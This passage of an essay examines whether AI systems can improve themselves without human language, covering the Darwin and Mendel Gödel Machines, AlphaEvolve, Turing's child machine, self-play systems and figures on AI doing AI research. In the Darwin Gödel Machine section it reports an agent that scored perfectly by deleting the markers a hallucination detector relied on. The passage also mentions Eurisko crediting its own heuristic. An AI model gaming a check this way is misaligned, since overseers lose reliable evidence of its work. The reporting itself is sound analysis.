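Zhang and colleagues applied the loop to a whole coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. They gave up Schmidhuber's demand for proof and tested each change on coding tasks. The system starts with one agent and builds an archive. Each round has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
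2. The parent analyses the logs of its earlier attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The evaluator tries the child on ten tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7% when the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the tasks. Most of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but one influential descendant had a tool that replaced a single exact piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

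To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop again with the first agent doing all the editing. The agents it produced could get better at the tasks, but the editor stayed the same. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, 11 points below the full version. That difference is probably the best evidence for premise 3 from any of these systems, because the full version differed only in letting improved agents make the next improvements. The full version's new agents were also more likely to be able to edit code at all (51.3% against 32.5%). Still, the version with the fixed editor made about two thirds of the full version's gain. Each run took about two weeks, so it is hard to check how much of the difference was luck. The researchers reported repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where the results were fairly stable.

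A third version kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. It reached only 23.0%, barely above the starting point. A bad change left it with a worse editor and no other agent to return to. This fits Hall's argument about communities quite well, since a single line of agents got stuck and a varied population did not.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in which the model invented results for tools it had not run. Their code inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran, and treated a marker in the model's own text as evidence of an invented result. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the detector with nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating happened more often when the functions were visible. A score is only a proxy for the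 intended goal, and a system that edits its own code has more ways to exploit it than one that only writes answers.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in 2025, is a more general tool. Users mark the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and write a second program to score the results. Gemini models generate the changes, and AlphaEvolve includes earlier programs that scored well in the next prompt as examples. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best.

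AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the model it runs on. The calculation became about 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore contributed to the development of its own model. But the models inside it stayed the same during the search, and saving 1% of the training time does not make the next model noticeably better at finding savings.

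### The Mendel Gödel Machine

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the archive but gave the editor better evidence. Earlier systems usually showed the editor the record of one failed attempt, which might have failed because of a weakness in the agent or just because the task was awkward. Liu and colleagues sometimes showed it one agent's records on two tasks, so that it could look for a common fault, and sometimes two agents' records on the same task, ideally one failure and one success.

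The new system used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Its score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the final agent did equally well on the full set of 225. HGM, an earlier system that used single records, reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and edits. On SWE-bench, the new system rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, or six more tasks out of 60, while HGM reached 73.3%.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Liu and colleagues had the budget for few repeated runs. When they removed comparisons between agents from their system but kept comparisons between tasks, it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than HGM scored without either kind of comparison.

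One of the most useful changes was an instruction for the agent to read tests as strict contracts before writing any code, keeping exact names, expected values and error messages. A program can follow such an instruction only if some part of it understands the instruction. Much of an agent's scaffolding consists of instructions to a language model, so in this case the program being improved uses language, as does the system proposing the changes.

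Liu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the process. It treats an agent as a list of L design choices, of which d are wrong. An agent solves a task only if the k choices that matter for it are all right, so its chance of success is

((L − d)/L)^k

With 20 choices, 5 of them wrong, and 4 that matter for each task, the agent solves about 32% of tasks. Correcting one choice raises this to 41%. Comparing records narrows down which choices might be wrong, so each edit is more likely to correct a real mistake. But the editor's skill at correcting the mistakes it finds stays constant in the model, and when d, the number of wrong choices, reaches zero, no improvements remain. Comparing records therefore helps the agent reach its maximum success rate sooner, whereas premise 3 requires the editor's own skill to keep rising.

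### The parts that stayed fixed

| System | Goal language | Proposer | Evaluator | Gain | Fixed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Rules in Lisp | Heuristics that alter definitions | Scores for interest | Rediscovered prime numbers | The heuristics |
| Eurisko | Rules in structured Lisp | Heuristics it could alter | Scores for worth; simulated battles | Tournament wins, with Lenat's help | The program that ran the heuristics |
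| Gödel machine | Reward formula and axioms | Proof search | Proof | None of substance so far | The hardware |
| AERA | Goals coded in the seed | Models built from experience | Success of predictions | Learned interviews with a 100-word vocabulary | Management of motivations |
| AutoML-Zero | Accuracy score | Random changes | Small image tasks | About 84%, against 82% for a simple network | The evolutionary search and basic operations |
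| STOP | Scoring function in code | GPT-4 | Test tasks | 21.2% to 75.1% on a new logic task | GPT-4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Test scores on tasks described in English | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an evolving agent | Coding tests | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench | The model, the archive rules and the choice of parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Scoring program, with optional English | Gemini models | The scoring program | One fewer multiplication; 1% off Gemini's training time | The models during a search |
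| Mendel Gödel Machine | Test scores on tasks described in English | Qwen3.6 in an evolving agent | Coding tests | 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot | The model and the rules for choosing edits |

In the last four systems, most of the ability to propose good changes came from the language model, which the loop could not alter. Zelikman and colleagues therefore say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but training a model costs far more than editing a tool, and they left that step to later work.

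Improving the scaffolding still helped. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their original agent, it solved only 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, about as many as the older model had. In the evolved agent it solved 59.5%, because better tools let it use ability it already had. But a loop that edits only the tools can improve the agent only so far, since the tools will eventually make good use of whatever the model can do.

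### Yudkowsky's stages

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on levels of organisation divides self-improvement into stages. At the first stage, a system applies fixed routines until they can make no further improvements, as an optimising compiler does. At the second, it searches, so more computing power can produce more improvements. But steady gains require exponentially more computing power, and the search can find only certain kinds of improvement. In the later stages, the system understands its own design well enough for one improvement to make others possible, until the process eventually sustains itself.

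AM and AutoML-Zero fit the second stage. Eurisko went slightly beyond it for a time, because a better heuristic could help to find other heuristics. The Gödel machine belongs at the last stage by definition, but any version that people could run today would be occupied with a second-stage search that takes a great deal of computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine has some features of the third stage, because its agents proposed changes by reasoning about their own failures, and improved agents were somewhat better at editing. But most of the understanding was in a model that the agents could not inspect or change.

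Yudkowsky also warned that self-improvement is not a shortcut to AI. He argued that builders cannot leave out the difficult parts of intelligence and expect a simple program to supply them, because a program must already be quite intelligent to make better changes than its programmers would. Later results mostly support him. STOP needed GPT-4 to improve itself, and weaker models made it worse. The later systems also started from models that companies had trained at great expense. Friedenbach's plan to remove everything that the remaining parts could rebuild relied on the shortcut that Yudkowsky thought would not work.

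### Outside criteria and introspection

Theoretical work in 2026 has proposed two general conditions for self-improvement: the loop needs a criterion from outside the system, and it needs an introspective architecture, meaning one that represents the system's own workings in a form the system can examine and change.

If a system judges changes only by standards that it can also change, it can raise its score by lowering the standard. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic did something similar, and so did the agent that removed the markers. Requiring a criterion outside the system's control therefore seems right as a practical rule. The criterion does not have to involve language, because a stopwatch, a proof checker or the result of a game can serve. The rule also doesn't specify how good the criterion has to be. A fixed test stops being useful once the system has solved everything in it, even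 if the system can't change the test. With 93% of the Polyglot tasks solved, that test can measure little further improvement.

There is less evidence that introspection is necessary. AutoML-Zero found better learning algorithms without it, although it was not improving itself. STOP and the two recent Gödel machines made large gains by reading their own scaffolding and records of their own behaviour, but not the internal workings of their models. AERA represents much of its own operation explicitly, but its experiments do not show that this made its learning accelerate. Introspection may well be necessary for improvement that continues indefinitely, since a system can hardly redesign a part it cannot examine, but none of these systems has improved far enough to test that.

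If both conditions are correct, they favour a system with exact tests and readable code, roughly what Friedenbach wanted. They do not explain where ideas for changes come from, and AM and Eurisko failed for lack of good ones.

### Whether language made the difference

Unlike the earlier systems, those built on language models made useful changes to programs much longer than the few lines of Lisp in an AM concept. But they also had larger models, vastly more computing power and a great deal of stored knowledge about programming, so this advance may not be due to language.

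Language ability alone is a poor explanation for these results, because GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had it and made STOP worse. Model size does not explain them either. Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B-A3B, a coding model with more than twice as many parameters as their main one. Its agent improved from 33.3% to 41.7% on SWE-bench, while the smaller model's agent reached 78.3%. They suggest that the smaller model reasons better and so diagnoses failures better, but their figures only weakly support this. The smaller model's agent gained 10.0 points, only slightly more than the larger model's 8.4. The smaller model also scored 21 points higher on a separate coding test, so its advantage may come from programming skill rather than reasoning.

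Stored knowledge is a better candidate. The genetic algorithms and simulated annealing that GPT-4 suggested are standard methods described many times in its training data, whereas AutoML-Zero had to find even basic methods by trial and error. A proposer that already knows hundreds of methods will try far fewer of the useless changes that Lenat identified as the problem. If this is right, language matters because most of that knowledge was available in writing. STOP got better results with a goal written in code, which suggests that the loop may need few words once the model has learned that knowledge.

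AlphaEvolve's results got worse when its developers removed background information about the problem from the prompts, so words can still help during the search. They also got worse when it used only a small model. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor used no human language, yet it found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with just 47 multiplications in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Its developers had built the search specifically for matrix multiplication, whereas AlphaEvolve used the same models for matrices, Gemini's training code and job scheduling in data centres. Language seems to have made AlphaEvolve more versatile, but it may give little advantage on a single problem that experts have already turned into a game.

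Researchers could test this more directly by running the code-only model described earlier, trained without comments or meaningful names, in a loop like STOP's and comparing it with a model of the same size trained on the original files. If the code-only model's changes passed the evaluator about as often, knowledge of code would be enough for this kind of self-improvement. If it stalled on longer programs as Eurisko did, the English in the files would have supplied something that the code alone did not.

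## Whether language can be learned afterwards

Suppose developers trained a model on code without comments or meaningful names, and it kept improving its own programs. It still couldn't read a bug report or a textbook. According to Premise 4, this gap is temporary, and the system will fill it once it has become a better learner. Friedenbach had a procedure for deciding which abilities a builder can leave out for the system to learn later.

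### The deletion test

The designer starts with a diagram of a complete human-level system, showing its specialised parts and how they connect. Friedenbach suggested beginning with OpenCog's, and doubted that a full diagram would fit on ten sheets of paper. The designer then takes each part in turn and asks whether the remaining parts could reliably rebuild it, given the necessary inputs and processing power. If they could, the designer removes it. Otherwise, the designer replaces it with the weakest version that would still let the system rebuild the rest. This continues until the diagram can't be simplified any further.

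Friedenbach called the procedure a local search. Each step considers only small changes to the current design, so the designer may have to repeat the search from other starting diagrams. His own version removed language processing. Hall had reasoned similarly about programming an adult mind directly, arguing that adults can still learn and form concepts, so anyone able to program those abilities might as well program them first and let the machine learn the rest.

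The test allows rebuilding to take any amount of time, data or computing power. The table applies the test to an invented design with six parts, under three assumptions.

| Part | No limits | Ten years in a data centre, with cameras and a large library of text | Ten years in the same data centre, without cameras or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Pattern learner | Remove | Keep | Keep |
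| Program writer, with a way to test programs | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Vision | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Store of facts about the world | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Language | Remove | Probably remove | Keep |

With unlimited computing time, the program writer could try every possible program until one passed the tests for the missing part. But there are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, roughly a dozen characters of text, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. An engineer therefore learns nothing useful from a test that removes parts and allows unlimited time to replace them.

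The planner can be left out at the start in every case, because good search methods are short and the system can test them on puzzles. Language can probably be left out in the second case, since the pattern learner could study the library. In the third case, even a good pattern learner could not learn English, because it has no English to learn from. Hall compares a self-improving mind to a growing animal. A small animal eats more slowly than a large one, but given time, it could eat all the same food. Premise 4 relies on roughly this idea, and it assumes that somebody supplies the material to learn from. Friedenbach's phrase about necessary inputs obscures much of the difficulty, because a system needs a great deal of English to learn the language.

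The order in which language and facts are removed from the design can also matter. A system that still has language can relearn facts by reading. Without those facts, language is harder to relearn, because a reader needs to know how big toy boxes are to choose the right meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen." A large enough library may avoid this problem, since language models learned facts and language together.

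The test also allows a designer who can't safely remove language to keep a weak version of it, such as Basic English or the Lojban that Goertzel wanted to teach first. Friedenbach doesn't explain in the comment why even a weak version would be unnecessary.

### Specialised parts and reasoning about code

Friedenbach's critic in the thread doubted that any general ability would be left to do the rebuilding. The critic thought general intelligence might be nothing more than many modules working together, each specialised for one kind of task. Universal methods such as Solomonoff induction, which predicts data by weighing every program that could have produced it, were interesting in theory, but nobody knew how far they would apply to real problems without specialisation. The critic granted that the brain's basic architecture is fairly general, but said it has developed into thousands of specialised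 modules. Evolution might count as the general process that produced them, though it had no goal, and human-like intelligence may have been a lucky accident.

Friedenbach agreed that a finished system would contain many small specialised programs, but denied that people had to write them all. Neural networks have since made his answer more convincing. Designers build a language model from many copies of the same basic layer, and different parts take on different jobs during training. So a builder can start with a general method and let specialisation develop, as long as there is suitable data for each ability.

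The critic also replied that treating code as data is easy, while reasoning about code is hard. He pointed out that neither Lisp nor Eurisko had led to AGI, and thought that a machine able to write code like a human programmer was at least 20 years away. Another participant added that a program with access to its own code, but without good techniques for changing it, will mostly mess itself up.

Friedenbach answered that machine-learning systems were already writing classifiers, programs that sort data into categories such as spam and ordinary mail, better than any human could. His design would build its classifiers in a language with a strict type system, so that other parts of the program could reason about them. The critic replied that by the same logic his pocket calculator was better at mathematics than Newton, because it worked out cosines faster. He asked whether Friedenbach's system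 could at least beat random forests, a common type of classifier, on a standard benchmark, but Friedenbach gave no such result.

The critic had the stronger argument, because producing a classifier is much easier than writing programs in general. But his 20-year estimate was too long, as language models were writing much of their developers' code 12 years later. These models learned to reason about code from files full of English, so their success is little evidence of whether a design could reach the same level without English.

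### Text, conversation and shared experience

A system could learn language from text alone, from interaction with people, or from experience of the world that it shares with them. Premise 4 is more plausible for some of these methods than for others.

Language models learned mainly from text. Their designers gave them no grammar, dictionary or parser, only a general method for predicting what comes next. This is the best evidence for premise 4, because it confirms that a general learner can acquire language processing that its builder left out. Friedenbach was right about that when many specialists still wrote grammars by hand. But the models started from random numbers and could do nothing before training, so nobody has tested what happens when an AI system that can already program well but has no human language starts to read.

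There is no obvious reason why a system that could improve its own programs before it understood language would do worse at learning language afterwards. If it had enough text and computing power, it could write a program that trains a blank network to predict the text, as human developers do. It would have to invent the training method itself, because it could not read the research papers. It would also have to connect the network's words with what it already knew.

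Commented code would help a system that understands programs connect words to their meanings. European scholars had plenty of Egyptian inscriptions but could not read hieroglyphs until they had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in hieroglyphs and Greek. Comments could help in a similar way. If the system often found "sort the list" beside routines that it knew put items in order, it could work out what the words meant. It would probably learn the vocabulary of computing quite quickly, and words like "damp" or "embarrassed" much more slowly.

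Learning by interaction needs less text, because a teacher can correct mistakes and answer questions, but it takes up the teacher's time. Someone who talks to a machine at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day supplies about 26 million words a year. At that rate, a trillion words would take about 38,000 years, and developers train language models on several trillion. Children learn language from perhaps a hundred million words by their early teens, so learning from far less is possible, but a system taught by conversation would have to learn much more efficiently than today's models.

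Shared experience links words to things other than words. AERA learned to talk about coloured blocks while watching people handle them, and a robot that lifts boxes can connect "heavy" with the effort of lifting them. A restricted interface provides hardly any such experience. To provide it, the builder would have to add cameras or a body, and find people willing to talk about what the machine can see.

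### Turing's child machine

The plan to build a simple learner and teach it the rest is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1948), in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, proposed training machines as people train children. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that about sixty people programming at his own speed might write an adult mind in fifty years if none of their work was wasted. He suggested writing a child's mind and educating it instead. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall estimates that this teaching would take part of one adult's time for 20 years, or less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind directly.

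Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would convey too little, so the teacher needed another channel. He thought a machine could learn to obey orders in a symbolic language, which is close to Friedenbach's interface. He also cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online chapter about Turing, he used her case to argue that education does not depend on the usual senses, as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. This supports the idea that a narrow channel can be enough, but Keller's teacher used such a channel to spell out English words, and Keller learned most of what she knew through them.

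For decades, nobody could build a machine that learned as a child does. In 1958, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program meant to learn from experience as effectively as people do. According to Hall, it led to much work on logic and planning but never showed the general learning ability that had motivated it. Later systems either learned from experience within an area their designers had fixed in advance, or were general but gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them.

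Language models fit the notebook description fairly well, since each has a short program and billions of adjustable numbers. But they are trained mostly on text, which is quite unlike how a child learns.

Turing also wondered what to teach a machine first. Many people favoured an abstract activity such as chess, while others preferred to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both.

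### Learning without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, shows how much the first option can achieve. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. A neural network estimated which moves looked promising and who was likely to win. A search used those estimates to look ahead and usually chose better moves than the network alone would have. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the result of the game, which made the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised processors, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time.

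Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried something similar for reasoning. Their system sets its own problems, solves them and learns from the results. Each problem concerns a program, an input and an output. Given a program that doubles every number in a list, the system may have to predict the output for [1, 4], or find an input that produces [2, 8]. In a third type of problem, it sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python runs the code and checks the answers, so no person has to mark them.

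One model plays both roles, proposer and solver. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted response. For a valid problem, the proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 otherwise

If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The proposer receives nothing for a problem that the solver always or never solves, so training favours problems that are hard but solvable. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and report that the system could have started without it.

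The best-known version averaged 50.4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics. The best earlier system of the same size in the comparison scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 examples that people had collected. But the published algorithm requires a language model that has already been trained, and the results depended heavily on which one the researchers chose.

| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
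|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The "zero" in the title therefore refers only to the last stage of training. The starting models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of human text and code. Llama was slightly larger than the middle Qwen model but gained less than a third as much, which suggests that earlier training mattered a good deal. An untrained network would hardly ever produce a valid Python program, so it would have almost no problems to learn from.

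The self-play also uses English. When the system must write a program from examples, it gets a description in ordinary language too, because infinitely many programs fit any set of examples. Zhao and colleagues found that the models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their code, although nobody had trained them to. R-Zero and SPIRAL, two other self-play systems from 2025, also start from pretrained language models. These experiments show that a system can keep learning without new human examples once it has language, which is close to the reverse of premise 4.

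### Why English is different from chess

Everything AlphaZero learned about chess follows from the rules. Because the rules determine which positions are winning, a program that plays enough games can discover every good opening without human examples. What a short program does to a given input also follows from rules. But no set of rules implies that "dog" means a dog. English is a collection of conventions that people happened to settle on, and a system cannot derive them by playing against itself. Two copies of a program that had to cooperate might well invent a language, but its conventions would not be those of English.

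In claiming that a seed AI could rediscover language processing, Friedenbach conflates methods for processing language with knowledge of a language. A method for parsing sentences or predicting text is an algorithm, and a system could find one by experimenting, much as AutoML-Zero found small neural networks. But words and their meanings are facts about people, so the system has to learn them from people or from what people have written.

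Answers are also harder to check in human language than in code. Python can confirm that a list is correct in a fraction of a second. A system might take "Could you look at the fan when you get a chance?" as a question about its abilities, and no interpreter would report an error. Prediction error provides an automatic score for learning from text, but a system can predict the usual reply to a request without doing what the person wanted. To find out whether it did what the person wanted, the system needs that person's reaction, which takes far longer to get than a result from Python.

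### Language came first

The systems that now help to improve AI learned human language and programming largely from the same training data. Their abilities appeared in a clearer order, since language models could hold a conversation before they could do much useful work on AI.

That order reflects which route was cheaper for the people who built these systems. They had an enormous stock of human writing, which Nick Bostrom calls a content overhang, and could collect much of it at little cost. They also had customers who would pay for a machine that understood English. A builder with plenty of computing power but no such stock of writing might have found it easier to start with games or formal proofs.

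An easier method can work without ruling out a harder one. People first flew in balloons in 1783 and in powered aeroplanes in 1903. Balloons were easier to build, but their success was no evidence that a machine heavier than air could not fly.

The failures of systems without language are better evidence against Friedenbach's route, though still not very strong. AM and Eurisko stalled, but they ran on computers far weaker than a modern phone. DeepMind later spent heavily on programs that learned through games. Those programs did not become general programmers, but nobody had designed them to. Once language models began to succeed, most of the money and researchers went to them, and hardly anyone has tried to build a seed AI without language using the computing power of the 2020s.

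Anyone who tried now could also include a trained language model among the necessary inputs in the deletion test, since companies publish models for others to download. This option did not exist in 2014. Language would then be among the easiest parts to remove, because the system could download a working replacement in an afternoon. The system would still depend on human writing, which the downloaded model had learned from.

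## Whether writing programs is enough to advance AI

A self-improving system that had downloaded a language model would still have to turn it into a better AI. According to premise 5, programming skill is enough for that. But coding is only part of AI research, and progress may depend more on the other parts.

### The steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a language model learns faster if it is trained on easy texts before hard ones. She has to choose this question over many others that would use the same computers. She reads what earlier researchers found when they tried it. She then designs a comparison between one model trained on the texts in order of difficulty and another trained on the same texts shuffled, and decides how many times to repeat each run. She writes the code and runs it, perhaps for a week on several hundred processors. If the first model's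 prediction error is 1% lower, she has to judge whether that is luck and whether the gain would hold in a much larger model. Finally, she has to persuade her colleagues to use the method in the next big training run.

| Step | Use of human language | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Learning what others need and have tried | Judgement about which answers would matter |
| Reading earlier work | Essential | Time, and a sense of which results to trust |
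| Designing an experiment | Little, if the question is exact | Judgement about what could mislead |
| Coding it | Little for an exact task, more in a large documented codebase | Skill at programming |
| Running it | Almost none | Computing power |
| Interpreting the result | Little for numbers, a lot for text | Judgement about luck and scale |
| Coordinating with people | Essential | Trust, and other people's time |

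Interpreting results requires more understanding of language in AI than in most engineering, because the main products are now language models and part of the evidence is the text they write. A system that doesn't understand language can calculate a model's prediction error, but it can't read an answer and recognize that it doesn't address what the user asked.

Premise 5 could be true in two ways. Coding might take up so much of the work that a very fast programmer removes most of the delay. Or a system might use programming to replace the other steps, for example by trying a thousand experiments where a researcher with good judgement would have chosen ten. This requires less judgement but more computing power. It was practical for AutoML-Zero because its candidates were tiny, but hardly anyone has the computing power for a thousand runs like the one in the example.

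### How much a faster programmer helps

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a researcher spends 40% of her time coding and a machine does that part ten times as fast, she finishes about 1.6 projects in the time one used to take. Instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7.

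Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how much code AI writes. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the attribution has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically. Anthropic's leaders have estimated the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

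The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

The figure is hard to reconcile with a simple bottleneck in work other than coding. Thomas Kwa, of the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, examined what it implies for researchers, and a commenter explained part of the reasoning. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still required as much of that work, then even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise means that the other work also got faster, or that much of the new code needed little of it. Another commenter favoured the second explanation, suggesting that code that is easier to produce lets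 a company test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

Evidence from ordinary software supports that second explanation. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Software releases differ from research results, but both require somebody to decide what is worth making and whether it works.

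At Anthropic, the delay moved to code review, because people could not read changes as fast as Claude produced them. The company added an automated reviewer, also based on Claude. When staff tested it on old changes, they found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, considers this kind of checking the main obstacle. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that a system that can't tell whether its own work is good may stop improving after one round.

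### Fixed goals and open questions

Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

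This part of AI research would suit Friedenbach's design best. The goal is exact, a timer and a set of tests serve as the evaluator, and the system can rewrite, run and time the code without talking to anyone. A system that knew no English could attempt the same task, though nobody has shown that one could do it nearly as well.

Anthropic has also tried Claude agents on a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The comparison is uneven, since two people working for a week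 put in far fewer than 800 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. A high score on a small test does not show whether a result will transfer, which is one of the things the researcher in the earlier example had to judge.

To measure judgement more directly, Anthropic went through records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026 and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

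Those moments make the models look better than they are, because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher chooses badly and 20% when the researcher chooses well, it would do better than the researcher on half of all decisions only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. Good researchers presumably do better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still notable, although Claude models both made the suggestions and judged them.

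Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be strict about work that competes with their own. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's account that its models fall short in choosing goals and deciding which results to trust.

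OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. But a person had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully.

### Whether judgement can be automated

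The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that writing programs leaves out the most important part of advancing AI. AI systems improve against objectives that people supply, such as lower error or faster code. He asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or genetics. He expects major advances in AI that require new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. He compares the problem to building a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components, but a reaction that works in isolation may fail when other compounds are present.

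Klainerman also thinks that written language leaves out the process of discovery. He quotes Einstein's remark that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". Published papers contain ideas that somebody has already put into words and symbols, so a model trained on them learns from the results but not from the thinking that produced them. If that is right, having a new idea doesn't require human language, and learning from language isn't enough to teach a model how to have one. But Einstein's report about his own mind is weak evidence about minds in general, and he had read a lot of physics, so language may still have contributed to his ideas.

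Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Important new designs, such as the transformer behind today's language models, appear years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at that kind of work. Anthropic adds that judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire.

Neither side claims that current systems invent new frameworks for research, and Klainerman accepts that machines can improve particular components under human direction. They disagree about how far a series of small improvements can go before it needs an outside idea. For premise 5, this means that a system limited to programming might advance AI for several years within an existing design and then stall because it lacks a better one. Small improvements could still be very valuable, since they have accounted for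 much of the field's recent progress.

### How much faster research has become

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal work records and rated the work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works without any human involvement.

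At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself warned about using AI to evaluate AI's work.

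The index measures who does the work, and research does not necessarily go faster when a machine does more of it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

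METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was the best outside check. Over eleven weeks, the researchers examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and internal staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On the company's own index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change.

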